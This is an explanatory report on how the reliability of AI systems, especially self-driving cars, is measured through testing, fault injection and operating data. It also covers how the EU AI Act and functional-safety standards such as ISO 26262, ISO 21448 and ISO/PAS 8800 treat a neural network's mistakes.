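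*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as American drivers, who are involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% requires observing (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which at the human rate would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

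Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that testers should count crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will protect people in driverless cars too. Bishop put the requirement at about a million miles. The rule of three gives 1.6 million miles for crashes reported to the police, or 0.8 million if we include an estimate of unreported ones. Counting crashes makes the test practical, but only if driverless cars have about as many deaths per crash as other cars. A system that avoids hundreds of minor bumps but sometimes fails to brake at high speed could pass the test and still kill more people.

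### How many faults to inject

Engineers who inject chip faults don't have to wait for rare events, but they need enough runs to estimate the share p of injected faults that cause a failure. The standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% margin e is 1.96 times as large, so

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e²

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so testers who don't know p use that value. For a margin of one percentage point, they need 3.8416 × 0.25/0.0001 = 9,604 runs. That margin is far too wide for rare failures. If 0.1% of faults cause a failure, testers need about 96,000 runs to measure that share to within a fifth of its value.

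The number of fault injections a test needs hardly depends on the number of possible faults. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues tested a small image network with 17 million possible faults, counting every bit of every weight stuck at 0 or at 1. They needed 16,625 injections for 99% confidence and a margin of error of one percentage point. A network with eight times as many possible faults needed only 14 more injections.

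Such a sample gives only an average for the whole network. Just 27 of the 16,625 injections fell in the first layer, too few to tell whether that layer is unusually vulnerable. Covering every bit position in every layer with the same precision would take 4.9 million injections. Ruospo and colleagues reduced this to about 208,000 by injecting fewer faults into bits that barely change a weight when flipped. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the value stored before the flip, and needed up to 72 times fewer injections than an earlier method.

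These margins apply only to the kind of fault that the testers injected. Bires and colleagues say that their method estimates the effect of single-bit flips and does not test whether real faults take that form. Tung and colleagues simulated broken GPU circuits and found that many faults do not. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) therefore adds faults that overwrite the results of a whole warp, a group of threads that a GPU runs together, because one fault in a shared circuit can affect every thread in the warp.

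In a hypothetical example, 2% of single-bit flips cause a failure, and 9,604 runs measure this rate to within 0.3 percentage points. If 70% of real faults are single-bit flips and the other 30% corrupt many values at once, and 40% of the latter cause a failure, the true failure rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40% = 13.4%. Injecting another million single-bit flips would narrow the margin around 2% but would not bring the estimate closer to 13.4%.

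### Reliability growth models

Developers normally fix the faults that testing reveals, so the failure rate should fall as testing continues. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the times between failures and uses it to predict the current and future rate. In the Musa-Okumoto model, a common one, the rate after testing time t is

λ(t) = θ₂/(1 + θ₁θ₂t)

where θ₂ is the rate at the start and θ₁ determines how quickly it falls. If the rate halves after 100 hours, it takes 900 hours to fall to a tenth and 9,900 hours to fall to a hundredth.

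Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated mean time to the next one was 289 units of running time, and the test had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimated mean had risen to 1,054 units, but the test had taken 70 times that long. Frequent faults show up first, so the remaining ones are rare and fixing each of them improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time.

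Butler and Finelli fitted a growth curve to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six recorded stages of debugging. The curve predicted that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet their aviation target, and that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

The failure rate in the Musa-Okumoto formula keeps falling towards zero, which may be too optimistic for learned systems. A programmer can often trace a bug to one line of code and fix it, but a neural network's mistakes usually depend on many weights, and retraining it to correct one answer can spoil others. Some inputs are also ambiguous. If a distant pedestrian and a post look identical in a foggy image, no amount of testing will let the network tell them apart.

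Bastani and Chen proposed that AI programs have a constant stream of failures that developers can't remove. Suppose a model starts with 10 failures per million uses, 8 of which developers can remove. Once they have removed 90% of those 8, the rate is 2.8. A reliability growth curve fitted to the decline might predict 0.3 next, although the rate can't fall below 2. A better sensor or a different network might lower this floor, but that would be a new design and need new tests.

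### From disengagements to robotaxi mileage

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every disengagement, which is when the system or the test driver decides that a person must take over. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analysed four companies' reports from December 2017 to November 2019. It fitted three growth models, including Musa-Okumoto, and a more flexible curve that can show whether those models suit the data.

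| Company | Cars | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,000 | 224 | 12,100 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279,000 | 154 | 8,300 |
| Pony.ai | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 4,400 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | 1,700 |

The disengagement figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, where driving is harder than in a quiet suburb, and a cautious test driver takes over more often than a bold one. A company could also improve its score by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Disengagements were useful mainly because the cars had driven too few miles for anyone to compare serious crashes.

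By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes over those miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

These are the company's own figures, but an independent study is consistent with them. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, the study covered 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. With 64 crashes, the margin of error is about 25%, so chance alone can't explain the gap. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and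 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though that figure is based on few miles.

Making the two rates comparable required some judgement, because Waymo has to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers often don't call the police. IIHS's *Rise of the machines* therefore included only the Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, based on researchers' reading of each crash description.

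There is much less evidence on deaths. At the national rate for human drivers in Kalra and Paddock's report, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if there had been none, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that it is no worse than human drivers. The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark, because it includes motorcycles and rural roads, whereas Waymo's cars drive on urban roads mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes.

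### Why the design matters

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone can't justify very high confidence. They point out that even a claim of one failure in 1,000 uses requires random test cases that match real use, a reliable way to check the results, and a future that resembles the past. Testing a claim of one failure in a billion hours would also take far too long. Aircraft makers reach that level because engineers understand the design in detail and have good reasons to believe that it contains few or no faults.

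Prior knowledge of this kind makes a short test far more informative. Suppose a review leaves engineers 95% confident that a system has no faults, and the system then runs for n hours without a failure. Even under the worst assumption about how often a faulty system would fail, the chance of a failure in the next 10n hours is at most about 4%. Without the review, the chance would be 91% by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. Most of the improvement comes from the review, since the chance of failure was already at most 5% before the test began.

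Operators can then proceed in stages, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A test of 10,000 hours supports 100,000 hours of operation in the first year, and that experience supports a longer period with more copies. Koopman objects that early users bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this acceptable if the initial risk is already tolerable. Koopman also rejects bootstrapping based only on tests and experience, as do Bloomfield and Rushby.

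The method is hard to apply to a neural network. Nobody can be 95% confident that a large learned model has no faults, because nearly all such models make some mistakes, and engineers can't yet predict those mistakes from the weights. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend putting simpler, well-understood guards around the model, like the braking monitor described earlier, and basing the claim on the guards. They concede that a self-driving car's guards may also need a learned model to recognise other vehicles.

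### The case for operating data

Supporters of large-scale operating data can reply that a car doesn't have to be as safe as an airliner. At 30 mph, human driving results in about 3 deaths per 10 million hours, about 300 times the aviation limit. Smart Cities Dive reports that Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, a group of American state road-safety offices, wants regulators to judge robotaxis by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than by a single viral video. Real traffic also includes events that no reviewer would have thought of.

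Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, Ashmore adds, engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

Waymo's operating data are now enough to settle whether its cars did better than human drivers on ordinary crashes in most of the places where they drove. They are not enough to test a much stricter target, such as a death rate a tenth of human drivers'. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a former head of Volkswagen, Herbert Diess, who thought that even a tenfold reduction in German road deaths would be a disaster if driverless cars caused the remaining 320. Showing that the cars had reached a tenth of the human rate would take 2.75 billion miles without a death. Waymo's cars had driven just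 over 220 million miles by the end of March and were adding about 50 million a quarter (Waymo, 2026). At that pace, they would need another 12 years.

Operating data also become available only after release, when passengers and pedestrians have already been exposed to the risk. Waymo calls its crash data "retrospective validation". To decide whether its system is ready, it uses a safety case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence.

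### What an update does to old evidence

Few AI systems stay the same for 12 years. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo changed how its cars cross junctions with dark traffic lights, so earlier crossings are weak evidence of how the cars behave now. Retraining a neural network is a bigger problem, because it can change every weight and so the output for any input.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount. A good record helps less than developers might hope. If the last n updates all succeeded and we know nothing else, the chance that the next one will succeed is

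(n + 1)/(n + 2)

or 92% after ten successes. Suppose the old version had run 3 million times without a failure, and a bad update would introduce a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses. The 8% chance of a bad update then adds an average risk of 83 failures per million uses, far above the one per million that the old version had demonstrated.

Severe new faults are the easiest to find. If the new version passes 5,000 tests, the added risk falls to about 0.6 per million, but those tests would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses. Developers can therefore rely on part of the old evidence if they have good reason to think the update changed little else. Otherwise, they need a much longer test.

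Leaving a system unchanged keeps its test evidence valid but also leaves its known faults in place. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect.

### Do better scores mean better reliability?

Developers can't wait for millions of uses after every change, so they rely on substitute measures such as accuracy on damaged images or the robustness ratios for agents. A better score on these is useful only if the system then fails less often in practice.

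CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a Stanford project that tested more than 500 image models. The researchers scored them on five measures:

- accuracy on familiar data
- accuracy on slightly changed data
- detection of unfamiliar inputs
- calibration
- resistance to deliberate attacks

Most changes to training improved only one of the five measures. For example, adding edited copies of the training images raised accuracy on slightly changed data but did not clearly improve calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs. If gains on one measure rarely carry over to the other four, they may not carry over to performance in use either, which none of the five assesses directly.

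Pre-training was an exception. Models trained first on a broad collection of data and then on examples of the task scored over 10% better on a combined measure, with slightly lower accuracy on familiar data. This is some evidence that a general improvement is possible, but the combined measure comes from laboratory tests. An operator with several past versions of a model can check more directly by comparing each version's test scores with its failure rate in service. If the versions with better scores did not fail less often, the operator should not use those scores to approve the next version.

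## What do laws and safety standards require?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some AI systems to be robust but sets no numerical threshold. Older safety standards for factories, cars and aircraft do set numerical limits, but mainly for hardware that wears out. Engineers disagree about how to apply those limits to a learned model's mistakes.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. Some are used in sensitive fields such as employment, education and biometrics (identifying people by physical features like their faces). Others are regulated products themselves, such as medical software, or keep a product such as a lift safe.

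According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, especially those from contact with people or other systems. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. These may include technical redundancy, such as backup and fail-safe plans, but redundancy is not compulsory. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A separate paragraph covers deliberate attacks.

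The article also requires an "appropriate level" of robustness, which is hard to reconcile with "as resilient as possible". A third computer would make almost any delivery robot more resilient, but few people would think it appropriate for a robot that can simply stop. A provider can't tell from either phrase when it has added enough safeguards.

Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires them to state the level of robustness for which they tested the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could lower it. A hospital that buys X-ray software should therefore be able to learn from the instructions how the software performs on an unfamiliar scanner, if someone has tested this.

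The Act's recitals aren't binding, but they give a clearer idea of what lawmakers intended. *Recital 75* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes "unexpected situations" among the causes of harm. Its main example of a safeguard is a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when it detects an anomaly or the system leaves "certain predetermined boundaries". This combines a runtime monitor with an operational design domain, and it suits systems that can safely stop.

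### No provider has to comply yet

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July, and that it took effect three days later. Systems in the sensitive fields now have until 2 December 2027, and those in regulated products until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, says the delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready.

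Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the 2028 date covers products in section A of the Act's Annex I. The 2024 Act lists cars and civil aircraft in section B, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. The Commission only has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for them.

### The robustness standard has a new number

A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Providers may use other methods, but they must then show that those methods are sufficient.

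The standard for robustness was going to be prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness". In February 2026, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the working group was about to send its final version to the Commission, before a public enquiry. The standards bodies have since split accuracy and robustness into separate parts. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. Accuracy is now Part 4, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, and robustness is Part 5, a project that DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry dates from 4 August 2026. DIN's German catalogue still shows the old title for Part 2, above a summary about transparency.

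The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 the only harmonised standard covered quality management. That standard took about a year from the start of its public enquiry, during which it drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough votes. If the robustness standard takes as long, its enquiry must begin by early December 2026 for it to be ready by the first deadline.

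CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European bodies responsible for the standards, decided to publish them sooner by skipping the final vote on a standard that passes its enquiry. They will address comments from the enquiry in the next version, so the first version may contain weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

### Is the duty too vague to test?

Article 15 contains no metrics or thresholds, and Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that this leaves providers with little idea of how to show compliance. A test must specify two things. The first, which they call "robustness of what", is the kind of performance that must stay stable. In a video filter for children, for example, blocking every harmful video matters more than letting every harmless one through. The second, "robustness to what", is the set of disturbances the system must withstand.

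The answers can differ even between similar products. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that look for disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a kidney-cancer classifier against six kinds of deliberate attack. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American X-rays. Requiring only one of these tests for all medical software would miss the risk that the other measures.

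A defender of the Act could reply that no single error rate would suit both recruitment software and lifts, and that standards exist to fill in such details. Tamponi and colleagues accept the need for general standards but also want more specific ones for each field, and a shared collection of recommended tests that experts can update quickly. This would make the duty easier to test, but the standards bodies are already late with the general documents. The collection would be quicker to produce, but following it would not create the legal presumption of conformity.

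### Spain's six steps

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a guideline to help providers in the meantime. It isn't binding. It recommends six steps:

1. Decide how robust the system has to be, and choose metrics.
2. Plan experiments.
3. Run them and record the data and results.
4. Compare the results with the chosen metrics.
5. Interpret them together, including how they change over time.
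6. Decide whether the system is robust enough, and if not, return to the step that needs correcting.

One of its examples is software that identifies false reports. The provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words in each at random, and checks how much the output changes. This tests local robustness, which concerns small changes around known cases. However, replacing a word such as "not" can change a report's meaning, so a different answer isn't always a mistake.

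AESIA also wants providers to verify global robustness, a guarantee for every possible input in a stated range. Such a guarantee is rarely realistic for a large network. In the guideline's example, a provider of software that recommends employees for promotion can't find a suitable formal method, so it uses statistical and practical tests instead.

The guideline explains the duty in enough detail for an engineer to start work, but the provider's design team still chooses the thresholds. An inspector could check that the team followed the six steps and kept records, but would have no official threshold to compare the results with.

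### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international series on the robustness of neural networks has a similar gap. Part 1 (2021) is an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which can certify that small changes don't alter an answer. Part 3, on statistical methods, was out for ballot as a draft until 27 April 2026.

The draft of Part 3 (ISO, 2025) requires developers to define thresholds and justify them in writing. They then test each disturbance separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations, such as darkness with rain. The draft distinguishes disturbances within the intended domain from conditions outside it. For speech recognition designed for German as spoken in Germany, background noise is a disturbance within the domain, while an Austrian speaker is outside it. After release, developers regularly collect new data and apply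 the same thresholds again.

A network also needs to be checked again when it moves to different hardware, because the number format or the order of the sums may change. The compiler bug in Claude's servers shows why this is useful, since it occurred on only one type of chip.

The draft lets developers choose the thresholds, and that choice can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 3% in rain. It passes if its developers allow the miss rate to rise by up to three percentage points, but fails if they allow it to do no more than double. Tamponi and colleagues also object that the series covers only neural networks and treats them as if they were all alike.

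### Random and systematic failures

Functional-safety standards, which deal with hazards from malfunctioning electronics, do set some limits themselves. Suppose a driverless car hits a pedestrian because its detector reported an empty road. There are at least three possible causes:

- A worn circuit in the chip produced zeros instead of the correct results.
- A programming mistake swapped the red and blue values in every image.
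- The chip and the program worked as intended, but the network had seen too few people with umbrellas during training.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, treats a chip wearing out as a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a particular chip will fail this way, but engineers can estimate how often chips of that type do. The standard therefore sets numerical targets, which for a system in continuous use range from fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at the lowest safety level to fewer than one in 100 million hours at the highest.

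The second cause leads to a systematic failure, which originates in the design, affects every copy, and recurs whenever the same conditions do. For such design mistakes, the standard prescribes working methods like design reviews, coding rules and tests, which become stricter as the safety level rises. It sets no failure-rate target for these mistakes.

ISO 26262 adapts this division to road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation occurs and whether someone could still prevent the accident. Failing to brake for a pedestrian would probably fall into the strictest class, ASIL D, because the injuries can be fatal, pedestrians are common and a driverless car has nobody to take over. The target for this class is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. In addition, at most 1% of the hardware's total failure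 rate may come from faults that can cause the accident directly and that no safeguard covers. If the hardware fails five times in 10 million hours, at most five of these uncovered failures may occur in a billion hours, which is half the rate set by the target.

The calculation is accurate only if the estimate of what the safeguards catch is accurate. For example, an engineer who relied on a check for infinities and "not a number" values could greatly overestimate the protection, because the broken circuits that Tung and colleagues simulated rarely produced them.

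The third cause falls under ISO 21448 (2022), which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Avižienis and colleagues would still call the gap in the training data a fault, but the standard's definition is narrower. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as umbrellas or low sun, and change the design or restrict its use. They also search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet. The car maker chooses and justifies how much risk may remain.

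### Where do a network's mistakes belong?

A trained network's mistakes look systematic in many ways. The network gives the same answer to the same image as long as its weights and arithmetic stay the same. Every copy makes the same mistake, so an identical backup doesn't help. Only a change to the design, such as retraining, removes the mistake.

However, the usual methods against systematic failures reveal little about these mistakes. Reviewers can read a short braking program, but they can't tell from a network's millions of weights that it hasn't learned about umbrellas. Software testers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests have run, but a single photograph runs nearly all the lines of a typical image network, because every image passes through the same multiplications.

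Engineers can instead treat the mistakes statistically, as they do failures from worn chips, because the situations that trigger them, such as a pedestrian carrying an umbrella, also occur unpredictably. But a network's error rate depends heavily on where it is used, and networks fall far short of the hardware targets. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the car passes ten an hour, it misses one every 1,000 hours on average. That rate is 100,000 times the ASIL D limit, though many of the misses would be harmless because the pedestrian is not in the car's path.

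ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and insufficient outputs of AI components in vehicles, and so draws on both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Covering all three is sensible because they need different remedies. Better training data, for example, can't fix a worn circuit. The car maker derives requirements for the network and its data from the safety goals for the whole car, then presents a structured argument that the network meets them. But the document is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among experts than a full international standard.

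Safety standards for AI are less settled outside the car industry. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults above the lowest safety level. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can apply existing safety standards to the first, need additional methods for the second, and have no adequate methods yet for the third. A more detailed series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

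### Aviation

The European aviation regulator, EASA, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team, but not advanced automation. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications.

Suppose a camera system uses a neural network to warn a pilot about people on a landing pad. Its developer has to define the operational design domain, meaning the conditions the system is designed to operate in, and show that the training and test data cover it. The developer also has to estimate how much worse the network will do on new images than on its training images, and test it in adverse conditions. After converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer, the developer verifies it again.

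EASA wants a mathematical limit on how much performance can drop on new images. Such limits exist, but for large networks they are often too loose to be useful. For example, a correct proof that the error rate is below 60% would not help the pilot.

### One pedestrian detector, six sets of requirements

The table shows the main evidence a developer would need for a pedestrian detector. The last row is for a detector on an aircraft.

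| Rules | Evidence about the detector | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 (only indirectly for cars) | Measures against internal and external faults, declared accuracy, any backup or safe stop | Provider, until a harmonised standard exists |
| ISO 26262 | Failure rate of the hardware, reviews and tests of the software | The standard, for hardware only |
| ISO 21448 | Conditions in which it misses people, and tests of the remaining risk | Car maker |
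| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements for the data, and an argument that the network is safe enough for the car | Car maker |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | Miss rates with and without rain, darkness and other disturbances | Developer |
| EASA's concept paper | Coverage of the operational design domain, expected loss on new images, a second check on the aircraft's computer | Developer, with EASA's agreement |

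Much of this evidence overlaps, so a developer could use one set of tests in rain and darkness for every row except the hardware part of ISO 26262. The limits are harder to reconcile, because the only fixed number in the table applies to worn hardware, and the network's mistakes are probably far more frequent than hardware failures.

A limit for the whole car would cover both. The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. Hardware that just met the ASIL D limit would use a tenth of this allowance even if every failure were fatal, leaving nine-tenths for the network, other software and any other hazards.

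To show by testing alone that a car meets this figure, its maker would need 30 million hours of driving without a death. At 30 mph, that is 900 million miles, more than three times the distance that Waymo's driverless cars had covered by the end of June 2026. Regulators therefore have to judge the maker's argument about the design, as well as the test results, before a new car goes on sale.
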